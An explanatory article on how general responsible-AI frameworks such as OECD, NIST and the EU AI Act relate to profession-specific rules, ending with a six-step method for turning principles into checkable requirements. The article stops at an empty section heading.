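# General and profession-specific frameworks for responsible AI: how principles become rules of practice

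## What general and profession-specific frameworks are

Responsible AI is the effort to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are fair, safe and open to scrutiny, with someone accountable for them. Governments, companies and international organisations have published many frameworks for it, and most of these apply to every field. Doctors, lawyers, surveyors and bankers also have duties specific to their professions. For example, a doctor must keep patients' information confidential, and a lawyer must not mislead a court.

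A general framework, which researchers also call "domain-agnostic", is a set of AI principles or processes meant for use in any field. A profession-specific or domain-specific framework is a set of rules or guidance on AI for one profession or industry, written in that field's own terms. People who write one usually start from the aims of a general framework, and then have to work out who in their field must do what, and when.

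### The basic terms

A principle is a broad aim, such as fairness or accountability, that doesn't specify what anyone must do. A requirement states what a named person or firm must do, precisely enough for someone else to check whether they did it. "Lenders should treat applicants fairly" is a principle. "The head of lending compares refusal rates for men and women every quarter and keeps the results for five years" is a requirement. A framework is an organised set of principles, requirements or processes. The term covers documents ranging from a one-page list of company values to a law that carries fines.

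"Responsible AI" has no settled definition in research. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) reviewed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that set out terms to define it. Many writers used it interchangeably with "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI". Definitions also differ on whether the field of use matters. The review proposes one that is the same for a hospital and a bank, in which responsible AI is human-centred, makes fair decisions that users can understand, and protects their privacy. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsible AI system as one that ensures auditability and accountability "according to specifications and the applicable regulation of the domain of practice", so nobody can call a system responsible without knowing where it will be used.

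An industry is a group of firms in the same line of business, such as banking. A profession is a group of people who have expert knowledge that their clients cannot easily judge, and who owe duties to those clients and to the public. They also answer to a body that can discipline them, in the worst cases by ending their right to practise or to use a professional title. A bank regulator, by contrast, acts mainly against the bank. Many people, such as a bank's in-house lawyer, work under both kinds of authority, while a loan officer at the same bank may belong to no profession in this sense.

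General frameworks sometimes use the word "professional" more loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards, expects organisations to act with "professional responsibility" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST uses a definition from the international standards body ISO, under which people who design, develop or deploy AI should recognise their influence on society. The definition does not cover what a surveyor owes to the client who ordered a valuation.

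### From a principle to a single case

Several layers of text lie between a principle and a decision about one client. International principles, which governments agree on, are at the top. National laws and frameworks come next, followed by the rules of an industry or profession, and then a firm's own policy. At the bottom, one person decides what to do in a particular case. Each layer should narrow the principle by adding who, what, when and how while keeping its purpose, a process philosophers call specification.

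One example is accountability at a bank in the United States that uses an AI system to help decide on loans. The top layer is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Under its fifth principle, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", according to their roles and the context. They should also keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. AI actors are all those with an active part in the life of a system, including the bank and the company that sold it the software. How the two should divide the blame for a bad decision remains open.

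The national layer is more specific. The outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) include documenting who in an organisation is responsible for managing AI risks, making those roles clear to staff, and having executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about the risks. These outcomes specify a type of person (an executive) and a type of evidence (a document), but they don't mention lending.

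The industry layer covers lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. One component covers governance and accountability, and another covers documentation and auditability. A bank must now expect outside examiners to review its documentation.

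The bank's own policy might then make the head of consumer lending answerable for the system and require a loan officer to review every refusal it recommends and record a reason before the letter goes out. In the case at the bottom, the system recommends refusing an applicant with freelance income. The loan officer notices that it has treated two months without invoices as unemployment, approves the loan and notes why. The layers above ensured that a named person made the decision and that the bank can later find out who made it and why, but they could not have settled whether to lend to this applicant.

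A profession's rules can also apply to the same case. If the loan is a mortgage and a surveyor used an AI tool to value the house, the surveyor's professional body may hold the surveyor personally responsible for the valuation, whatever the bank's policy is.

Without the industry layer, each bank would have to turn "executive leadership takes responsibility" into a rule for loan officers on its own. Two banks could write quite different rules, and an examiner would have no common text to hold either of them to.

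### Three general frameworks

The OECD's principles are the oldest and broadest of the three. The OECD adopted them on 22 May 2019, after a group of more than 50 experts had met four times to help prepare them, and calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The five principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The text also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and others may expect them to do their best to fulfil it. OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. The OECD revised the text in 2023, to bring generative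 AI within its definition of an AI system, and again in 2024, when it added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Three of the five principles call for measures suited to "the context". That flexibility presumably helped so many governments to agree, but it leaves most of the detail to more specific frameworks.

NIST's framework is a process for an organisation to run. Congress ordered it in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 as a voluntary framework for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions. A hospital that is thinking of buying a tool to flag fractures on X-rays might use them like this:

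- **Govern.** The hospital sets up what the other functions depend on: written roles, staff training, an inventory of its AI systems, and a plan for retiring them safely. NIST treats this function as running through the other three.
- **Map.** Staff establish the context. They write down what the tool is for, who will use it, which laws and norms apply, what its errors could cost and how people will oversee it. They should then know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
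- **Measure.** They test the tool before use and regularly afterwards, starting with the most significant risks, and note any risk that they cannot measure. People who did not build the tool take part in the assessments.
- **Manage.** They act on the measurements, for example by recalibrating the tool, limiting the harm it does or withdrawing it.

NIST divides the functions into categories and subcategories, which it says are not a checklist. Organisations may choose among them, so two hospitals could both truthfully report that they use the framework and have little in common in how they apply it. The framework leaves room for professional knowledge. The "context-specific laws, norms and expectations" under Map would include a radiologist's duties to patients, and another subcategory covers the proficiency of practitioners who work with the system. However, NIST does not list those duties,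 and whether an organisation needs to consult domain experts depends on its own tolerance for risk.

NIST writes profiles that narrow the framework to a technology or a setting. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026; the financial industry has its own version. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that NIST and the OCC now use for AI. The diagram accompanying the draft keeps the four functions.

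The EU AI Act of June 2024 is what lawyers call a horizontal law because it applies across industries. What a company must do depends on how risky its use of AI is. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses fall into eight areas and include credit scoring, sorting job applications and applying the law to facts in court. For these uses, companies must reduce risks, keep documentation and activity logs, use good data and arrange for human oversight, in addition to following the laws of their own industry. Most other uses carry few duties or none.

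The high-risk duties are not yet in force because EU lawmakers postponed them in June 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU law already regulates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and thinks the EU mainly gained time. A professional body drafting AI rules in Europe today can therefore build on a general law, but it cannot yet see how authorities will enforce the most demanding part.

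### The 2019 survey of guidelines

Many organizations had already written their own principles when the OECD adopted its set. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched the web and existing lists for such documents up to April 2019 and found 84. Companies issued 19 of them and government agencies issued 18. Almost nine in ten came out after 2016. The researchers identified the values in each document and grouped related words together, which gave eleven principles. None of the eleven appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

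| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where the documents differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, or who is responsible |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether the aim is to remove bias, to include more people, or to let people appeal |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether harm means discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury |
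| Responsibility | 60 | Who is responsible: developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it by technical means, more research or law |

Jobin and colleagues saw an emerging convergence in the counts, but also real disagreement about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Their method makes agreement look somewhat greater than it was. They counted a document towards "responsibility" if it mentioned accountability, legal liability or acting with integrity, which a lawyer would not treat as the same thing. Few of the documents defined responsibility or accountability, and some left open whether an AI system could itself be held accountable, as a person is. Thirteen of the 84 did not specify an audience, which makes it hard to derive a duty for anyone in particular.

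The recommendations could also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should take priority in such cases.

Professional associations and scientific societies issued only seven of the documents. Medicine was ahead of other fields, with texts from the American Medical Association, Britain's Royal College of Physicians and a group of radiology societies. The list includes no surveyors' bodies or bar associations. The search probably favoured documents in English, so it may have missed some.

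The number of guidelines has grown since 2019. By 2026 the OECD's Policy Navigator, an online repository whose entries include the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), drew on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Each of these sources can have many policies, so comparing this figure with the 84 documents of 2019 doesn't give a growth rate. The guidelines have also changed in kind. Most of the 2019 documents were statements of values or recommendations. The NIST framework, the EU AI Act and the OCC's guide for examiners have all appeared since, and each contains far more detail about who should do what.

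### Who writes the missing layers

For many professions, the layers between principles and practice are still thin or absent. Jobin and colleagues doubted that technical experts could fill this gap, or that anyone could fill it from the top down. Each group that might fill it has a limitation. A professional body knows its members' duties and can discipline them, but may know little about how an AI system fails. The company that built the system knows that much better, but has never met the client. Regulators have legal authority, but more often over firms or products than over an individual practitioner's judgement. A firm can write rules that fit its own software and staff, but they apply only within that firm.

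For each profession, somebody has to decide who writes the rules and whom they must consult. The writers must then turn a word like "accountable" into a rule specific enough that a disciplinary panel could find that a surveyor had broken it, while preserving the purpose of the original principle.

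## Deciding what should stay common to every field

People who write AI rules for a profession have to decide how much to keep unchanged from general frameworks. If they keep too much, a surveyor who reads the rules still won't know what to do about a particular valuation. But a software company that sells to both surveyors and lawyers will face two sets of demands for one product if the professions share too little.

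### The case for common principles

Supporters of common principles make several claims, and a profession can accept some without the others. One concerns shared technology. A lawyer summarising a contract, a surveyor drafting a report and a doctor writing up a consultation may all use the same language model, which a company trained before any of them bought access. Some faults, such as a tendency to invent sources, therefore affect every profession that uses the model. No single profession has much influence over training, so it makes sense for one authority to oversee it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission alone already supervises general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends the Commission's role to more of the systems that companies build on their own models. It leaves national authorities in charge in certain cases, particularly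 where an industry already has a specialist supervisor.

That reasoning applies to the model but not to how people use it. The same technical fault may produce an invented precedent in a court filing and an invented sale price in a valuation, but a lawyer catches the error by looking up the case and a surveyor by checking sales records.

Another claim is that developers and their customers need one set of demands. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends building on the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Both apply across industries, and a hospital or a retailer will often know them better than the newer AI frameworks. Under the UN principles, the severity of a risk depends on how many people it affects, how grave the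 harm is, and whether anyone can put it right. A hospital can apply these criteria to software that ranks patients by urgency, and a law firm can apply them to a tool that searches for precedents. The harm from a missed heart attack may be impossible to put right, whereas a client may still be able to appeal after a missed precedent. The developer can give both customers risk information in the same format, but each must still decide how much risk is too much.

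Allison-Hope and colleagues expect a common base to spare companies many slightly different requirements, but they did not measure any savings. They chose their insights by a "repetition test", keeping the advice they found themselves giving repeatedly. Four of the five worked at Google when they contributed, and a company that sells to every industry has an interest in a single set of requirements. The general frameworks don't yet share a base. The OECD's 2024 revision refers to the OECD's own standards for business conduct, but the EU AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework refer to neither those standards nor the UN principles.

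The case is stronger for risks that fall between industries. Terrorist groups move between online platforms, so each company sees only part of what they do, and the companies have had to share warning signs. Allison-Hope and colleagues expect something similar with AI in finance, where the developer knows more about how it trained the system and the bank knows more about the system's inputs and outputs. Information can be split between professions in the same way. Suppose an update makes a language model more likely to drop the word "not" from its summaries. A hospital finds one odd discharge letter and a surveyor one odd lease summary. Neither has reason to suspect a pattern, and their regulators wouldn't normally see each other's reports.

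The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, addressed this problem in its 2024 report on AI accountability. It wanted accountability suited to each industry and a federal government better able to deal with risks that cut across industries. It suggested that the government might keep registers of high-risk AI uses, harmful incidents and audits, and oversee evaluation, certification and disclosure where needed. It also wanted the government to require sound AI governance from its suppliers, which would spread common demands through purchasing. Most of these proposals are specific tasks, and outsiders can check whether a register exists far more easily than whether an industry has respected a value.

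A register is of little use if hospitals and banks describe the same failure in different words, and so supporters also argue for shared terms. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, describe engineers who choose a single numerical measure of fairness and social scientists whose accounts of justice are too complex for anyone to build into software. They propose a common framework that meets six criteria:

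- It is broad enough to cover effects well beyond bias and privacy.
- People can turn its aims into actions, each with someone accountable for it.
- It adapts to many systems and settings while preserving a shared language.
- Teams repeat it throughout a system's life.
- Its instructions are clear enough for users of moderate skill, with published evidence that it works.
- People from several disciplines take part, as do members of the public whom the system may affect.

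They think impact assessment, in which a team predicts a system's effects on people and then measures them, can meet these criteria. Their main example is IEEE 7010, an engineering standard that covers twelve areas of well-being, from health to community. A team might decide that its system could worsen air pollution, choose an established measure of pollution, and check whether the level rises after launch. Members of the group helped write the standard, so they aren't neutral about it.

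Shared terms have drawbacks too. ANSI (2024), the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, noted that the many industries using AI terms have their own applications, risks and vocabulary, which makes standards harder to write. But at its listening session on health care and finance, it heard that a lack of industry-specific vocabulary was also a problem. Both complaints can be true. In a bank, "validation" can mean an independent review of a model; in a hospital, evidence that a test works on patients; and to a developer, one stage of tuning a model. A common glossary would mislead two of these groups if it gave "validation" a single meaning, but it would help all three if it recorded each meaning and used a different term for each.

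Finally, supporters say that no field should have to start from nothing. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 review that had already found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, too many for most people to sort through. Human rights law offers a list of possible harms that courts and UN bodies have interpreted for decades, and a professional body can check a draft against it for kinds of harm the draft has overlooked. But rules are harder to borrow than a list of harms. Schiff and colleagues concede that no table can match each harm to a remedy, and they call for guidance for particular sectors, types of system and uses. One example they mention is ALGO-CARE, an impact assessment for algorithms in criminal justice. It includes the question of whether human officers keep their discretion, which would not arise in valuing a house.

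### The comparison with medicine

General AI principles gained credibility from their resemblance to medical ethics, which has long relied on four principles: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubts that a similar set can guide the people who build AI. He argues that principles work in medicine because of the profession around them, and that AI development differs from that profession in four ways.

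Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies that owe this duty to their shareholders, and the people their systems judge are often not their customers. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also have to watch their budgets, but argues that strict regulation stops them from putting their budgets ahead of patients, while the rules on AI companies were patchy.

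Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt with professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Its current code gives detailed opinions on many practices and technologies. The codes of the two largest computing associations were short and theoretical by comparison. Developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their decisions affected people.

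Medicine also has methods for turning principles into practice. When treating a patient, doctors usually follow hospital policies and precedents rather than reasoning directly from a principle such as "justice". Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies have revised these policies and precedents over many years. Mittelstadt found that AI development had no proven equivalent and lacked medicine's legal and professional means of holding people to account. Programmers, for example, usually don't hold a licence that can be revoked, as doctors do.

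All four differences concern developers, but a profession's AI rules are mainly for people who use AI, many of whom already have what developers lack. Doctors and lawyers, for example, have long-established duties, tested procedures and disciplinary bodies. But a loan officer's bank may have interests that conflict with the applicant's, and the applicant may have no professional body to complain to. Mittelstadt's comparison is therefore a good reason to let doctors and lawyers specify AI principles for themselves, but a weaker reason to let bankers do so without a regulator.

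The history of medicine also supports having general principles. Medicine's own traditions did not prevent the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt recounts that the four principles then arose partly to correct a professional morality that critics found inadequate, and that respect for patients' own choices grew over time. A profession that builds its AI rules only from its existing code will carry over whatever that code overlooks. Patients and clients can appeal to a principle from outside the profession when its own standards are the problem.

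Developers' duties have changed somewhat since 2019, when Mittelstadt wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework. The EU AI Act now provides one for Europe, but it does not require developers to put a patient or borrower first. A hospital buying software still can't assume that the seller shares its doctors' loyalty to patients. This is a reason to have common legal requirements for developers as well as professional rules for doctors.

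### Broad words and particular uses

Mittelstadt also criticizes the words themselves. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can reasonably disagree about what they mean, and their different views lead to different rules. Two governments may sign the same sentence and not discover that they disagree until somebody tries to apply it.

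Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, it could lend to exactly those 140 people, but the approval rates would be 80% and 60%. It could instead approve 70 from each group, but it would then have to refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would not. Both policies are compatible with "treat applicants fairly", and better software would not settle the choice between them. A hospital that screens for cancer faces a different choice, because patients don't compete for a diagnosis and the main worry is missing more cases in one group than in another.

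Broad words such as "fairness" let people begin work before they have settled everything, and Mittelstadt accepts that at best they leave room to suit a rule to its setting. The harm comes when the people writing a rule treat agreement on the word as agreement on the rule. Mittelstadt argues that each step from principle to requirement involves a new value judgement, which needs its own justification. A bank that chooses equal approval rates, for example, has to explain why this measure suits this kind of loan, because the endorsement of fairness by dozens of governments doesn't justify that choice.

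LIRNEasia's *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2020), from a think tank that works on digital policy in Asia, proposes working upwards from particular uses of AI as well as downwards from principles. Its main example is health care. People already expect a doctor making a diagnosis to have a certain level of expertise, consider the evidence fairly, explain the diagnosis, and face an investigation if something goes badly wrong. Rule-writers can ask how each expectation applies when software is involved, such as whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor is accountable for a mistake. LIRNEasia compares AI with nuclear technology, where the ethics of power stations and of weapons have developed around different problems.

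This method produces answerable questions quickly and starts from norms that practitioners already accept. But it works less well where those norms assume that a person does all the work. LIRNEasia gives the example of a doctor and a diagnostic system that disagree, which a code about doctors alone does not cover. Some fields also have no detailed code to start from. And radiologists starting from X-rays would have no particular reason to think of the faulty summaries that turn up in both hospitals and surveyors' offices. In 2020, LIRNEasia thought it was too early to test whether starting from uses improves practice, so the proposal rested on argument, as did most of the case for common principles.

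### One set of requirements in seven industries

AI4People, a European forum of researchers, companies, public bodies and civil society groups, tried to combine the general and profession-specific approaches in *AI4People's 7 AI Global Frameworks* (2020). It took seven requirements from an expert group that had advised the European Commission in 2019. They cover human agency and oversight (keeping people in control of AI systems), safety and reliability, privacy and data handling, openness about how systems work, fair treatment, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Seven committees then applied the requirements to cars, banking and finance, energy, health care, insurance, legal services, and media and technology.

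The committees on cars, energy and insurance organised much of their work around the seven requirements. The health care committee discussed risk, danger and hazard, then case studies. The legal committee began with foundational principles for AI in law, followed by one set for developers and another for users. The requirements seem to have worked better as an outline for industries mainly concerned with a product or service than for fields whose practitioners already had an ethical vocabulary, though seven committees are too few to be sure. The legal committee had six academics and two Microsoft employees but listed nobody from a bar association or law firm, so it wrote more as an observer of the profession than as its representative.

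Human agency and oversight shows how much a requirement can change. The car committee kept the requirement's name, its purpose and its basis in people's right to self-determination. But it made the need for an override depend on how much of the driving the car does itself, using the engineers' scale from 0 to 5.

| Level of automation | What the driver must do | Override |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Drive, or be ready to take over | Available at any time |
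| 4 | Nothing, within set conditions | Only where it doesn't undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay |
| 5 | Nothing, anywhere | Not necessary |

At level 4, a passenger who grabs control halfway through a manoeuvre may make a crash more likely. At level 5, a compulsory override could exclude people who cannot drive, such as some elderly or disabled passengers, and could hand control to someone badly out of practice. The committee also wanted limits for drunk drivers, whose cars should require confirmation before giving them control.

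An override doesn't help a driver who isn't paying attention. The committee discussed a 2018 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla with Autopilot on. US investigators blamed the system's limitations and the driver, who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a phone game. The committee concluded that drivers also need information and training, and that cars should monitor their attention. In a car, "human oversight" therefore partly means using a camera to check that the driver is alert. A bank's loan officer has time to read the file, so the same requirement there can mean reviewing the decision before the applicant is notified.

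A general rule that every AI system must have an override would have been easy to check, but the committee would have had to reject it for level 5 cars. The OECD's 2024 addition on overriding or shutting down harmful systems comes close to such a rule, but it doesn't specify who should be able to do this, so giving that power to an operator in a control room might satisfy it. AI4People's results are recommendations, and they don't show whether carmakers who followed them built safer cars.

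### The same choice in European law

The EU has to make this choice in binding law, because many products that contain AI already have laws of their own. Annex I of the AI Act lists these laws in two sections, and DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, explains how they differ. Makers of high-risk products under Section A, such as medical devices, must comply with both the AI Act and their industry's law. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, the AI Act's requirements take effect once lawmakers have written them into the industry's law.

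Both routes are supposed to lead to mostly the same requirements. Under the European Union's amending regulation, industry laws in Section B will in due course include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The sections differ in who writes the final text and when it becomes binding. Manufacturers under Section A get a general text with a fixed date, but face some duplication. Those under Section B get a single rulebook in their industry's own terms, but must wait for it to be written.

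Medical devices have been at the centre of the dispute. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them from Section A to Section B (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The European Parliament went further on 26 March 2026, voting to move all Section A products to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE supported this and denied that it was asking for deregulation. On 7 May negotiators settled on a narrower deal. According to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, sustained German pressure led to an exemption for industrial AI, while medical devices stayed in Section A. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The deal has been in force since 27 July.

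Machinery has therefore moved to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the lawmakers' stated reason, which was that applying both laws together might create overlaps. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue the trade union side in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into machinery law. Until then, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

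Under the law in force in December 2026, medical devices must still comply with both the AI Act and device law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties gives device makers an extra year, until August 2028. The amending regulation also reduces duplication. The Commission may limit a duty in the AI Act where device law already gives equal or better protection. Manufacturers can add the AI Act's quality management requirements to the system they run under device law, and the organisations that test devices can apply once for approval under both laws. This is a third arrangement, in which the general rule stays in place as a minimum and the industry's rule replaces it only where the Commission finds the protection equivalent.

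It may not last, because the December 2025 proposal is still going through Parliament as part of a wider reform of device law. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, describes that position as largely keeping the Commission's text. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, and MedTech Europe's members would save money if less testing were required. The reform becomes law only if Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

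Stephen Gilbert, who researches medical device regulation, gave Medical Device Network a more specific objection. It was uncertain how, when or even whether all of the AI Act's requirements would be carried into device law, and Gilbert did not want important ones, such as human oversight, left unresolved. Raposo complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Moving the same demands into another law would not address that complaint.

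Gilbert's worry seems the more pressing for anyone who favours industry-specific rules, because the case for them depends on somebody writing them. In the machinery example, the general rule stopped applying directly before its replacement existed. Whichever section lists a diagnostic tool, a radiologist still needs guidance from the profession on what to do when the tool's reading differs from her own.

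### Sorting a draft rule by rule

Rule-writers can decide which rules in a draft are general by changing the profession each one names. For example, they can replace "surveyor" with "physician" and ask an experienced person from each profession to describe a breach. If the answers match, the rule can go in the general layer. If both people accept the rule but describe different breaches, the general layer should state the aim and each profession should write its own requirement. If one of them thinks the rule would do harm, it should apply only to the other profession.

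It also matters who can comply. A rule should be common when only the developer has the information needed to comply, or when only a body that sees several industries could spot the problem, even if each profession would have worded the rule differently. The table applies both checks to some typical rules.

| Draft rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells buyers how it tested the system and where it fails | General | Buyers in every field need this, and only the developer has it |
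| Firms report harmful incidents in a common format | General | One fault can appear in several industries |
| Staff judge a risk by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right | General | The questions work anywhere |
| Staff stop using a tool when its error exceeds 10% | Profession | That may be tolerable in a rough valuation but not in a drug dose |
| A person oversees the system | Aim general, method by industry | A driver has a second to react, and a loan officer may have a day |
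| The system treats people fairly | Aim general, measure by profession or industry | Reasonable measures conflict, and each needs its own defence |
| The practitioner tells the client before using AI | Profession | A surveyor can always do this, but an emergency doctor may have an unconscious patient |

Allison-Hope and colleagues advise putting broad direction and general processes into law, which is slow to change, and detailed answers to particular technical problems into industry standards, which are easier to update. They note that the EU drafted its AI Act before generative AI became prominent. They allow exceptions, since some uses are bad enough for the law to ban outright. A professional body could likewise put lasting duties in its code, and the names of tools and error limits in guidance that it reviews every year.

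Some rules need to be split into a part common to every field and a part specific to one profession. For example, "Explain the system's output" can become a common duty on developers to document which factors the system uses, and a separate duty on surveyors to justify a valuation in terms that another valuer could check. Whoever writes the common part should also name the body that will write the profession's part and set a date for it. The original rule should stay in force until then.

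## Turning a principle into a requirement

Once a professional body knows which rules it has to write, it can use several methods that philosophers, engineers and researchers have proposed for turning a principle into a requirement. Most of these methods cover only part of the work, but together they form a six-step procedure.

Suppose an association of hospital doctors wants to apply transparency to discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. Its members have started signing letters that a language model drafted.

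1. Collect the duties that members already have, from the profession's code, the law and past disciplinary decisions. Hospital doctors must already keep accurate records and tell patients about mistakes.
2. Match the principle to those duties and note what they leave out. The duty to keep accurate records covers a wrong dose in a letter, whoever drafted it. But it doesn't help a family doctor who wants to know whether anybody checked the dose.
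3. Narrow the principle by asking who needs to know what, and when. The family doctor will prescribe from the letter, and so needs to know whether a hospital doctor checked the list of medicines.
4. State a requirement that names a person and an action: "The doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge letter first compares every medicine and dose with the patient's chart, and confirms this in the letter."
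5. Name the evidence that would show whether members comply. A signature proves little, because a doctor can sign without looking. The hospital could keep the AI's draft with the final letter and have a pharmacist compare 50 letters with their charts every three months.
6. Check that the result still serves the principle. The association looks for a way to follow the rule and defeat its purpose. For example, the software might add "medicines checked" to every letter automatically. If the wording allows that, the association goes back to step 4.

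Writers can easily skip the last two steps, because the rule looks finished after the fourth. They may find at step 2 that two existing duties conflict, which they must resolve before drafting. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already written AI rules at roughly this level of detail for its members.

### What counts as narrowing

A rule can drift away from its principle as it becomes more detailed, so step 3 needs a test. The philosopher Henry Richardson supplied one in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Richardson was dissatisfied with two common accounts of how people apply principles. Deduction rarely works because most principles have exceptions that nobody has listed, and weighing principles against each other by intuition gives other people no reasoning to check. Richardson proposed that people should often make the norm more specific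 until it fits the case.

A more specific norm has to meet four conditions to count as a specification of the original:

- It has the same status, so a duty doesn't turn into a suggestion. "Doctors may wish to mention AI" fails.
- Anything that satisfies it would also satisfy the original, if both applied without exceptions. "The hospital uses a model that is 95% accurate" fails as a specification of transparency, because a hospital could do that and tell nobody anything.
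- It adds substance about who, what, when, where, why, how, by what means or to whom.
- The additions are relevant to the original. A rule that doctors disclose AI use only in letters longer than a page would fail, because length has nothing to do with the reason for disclosing it.

Medical ethics quickly took up specification. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* made medicine's four principles famous, adopted it in later editions. One of their examples starts with respect for the autonomy of competent patients and narrows it to following a patient's advance directive, the instructions a person writes for a time when they can no longer decide. But some directives are vague or don't fit the patient's condition, so the norm needs narrowing again, to directives that are clear and relevant. A profession should expect to narrow its AI rules in the same way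 as new cases arrive.

In Richardson's account, a specification is justified if it makes the whole set of norms more coherent, so that they fit together and support one another. The account leaves open who chooses the specification. Coherence rules out careless drafting but can leave several candidates. A bank could specify "treat applicants fairly" as equal approval rates or as equal treatment of people who would repay, and build a coherent policy around either. A profession's norms can also fit together well because they all suit its members. Someone outside the drafting group therefore has to be able to challenge the choice.

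### From values to design requirements

*Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), by the philosopher of engineering Ibo van de Poel, made specification easier for designers to use. It arranges the reasoning as a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In one example, housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, a norm under it is that hens have enough living space, and a requirement under that is a minimum floor area for each hen. EU law requires at least 750 square centimetres for each hen in a furnished cage.

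Designers move down the hierarchy from principles to requirements by making norms more specific. They can narrow where a norm applies, what it aims at or which means people should use. They then check the result by working back up and asking what each requirement is for. For example, a required floor area provides living space, which in turn serves welfare. A requirement that serves no such purpose probably doesn't belong in the hierarchy.

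The hierarchy is useful to a profession when part of a rule has to go into software. In the discharge letter example, the value is transparency and the norm is that a family doctor can tell what a person checked. The association's rule for doctors is one requirement under that norm. Another, for the software company, might be that the program doesn't release a letter until the doctor has confirmed each medicine separately. That would also close the loophole step 6 exposed, although a hurried doctor could still click through the list without checking it.

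Designers usually make these choices, but van de Poel wanted the hierarchy to make their judgements visible so that other people could dispute them. The bottom level is the weak point, because a number can look more authoritative than the reasoning that led to it. A farmer can give each hen 750 square centimetres and the birds can still suffer. Someone has to keep checking whether the number is enough to meet the norm, and a biologist who studies hens can judge that better than the engineer who designed the cage.

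### Starting from a professional code

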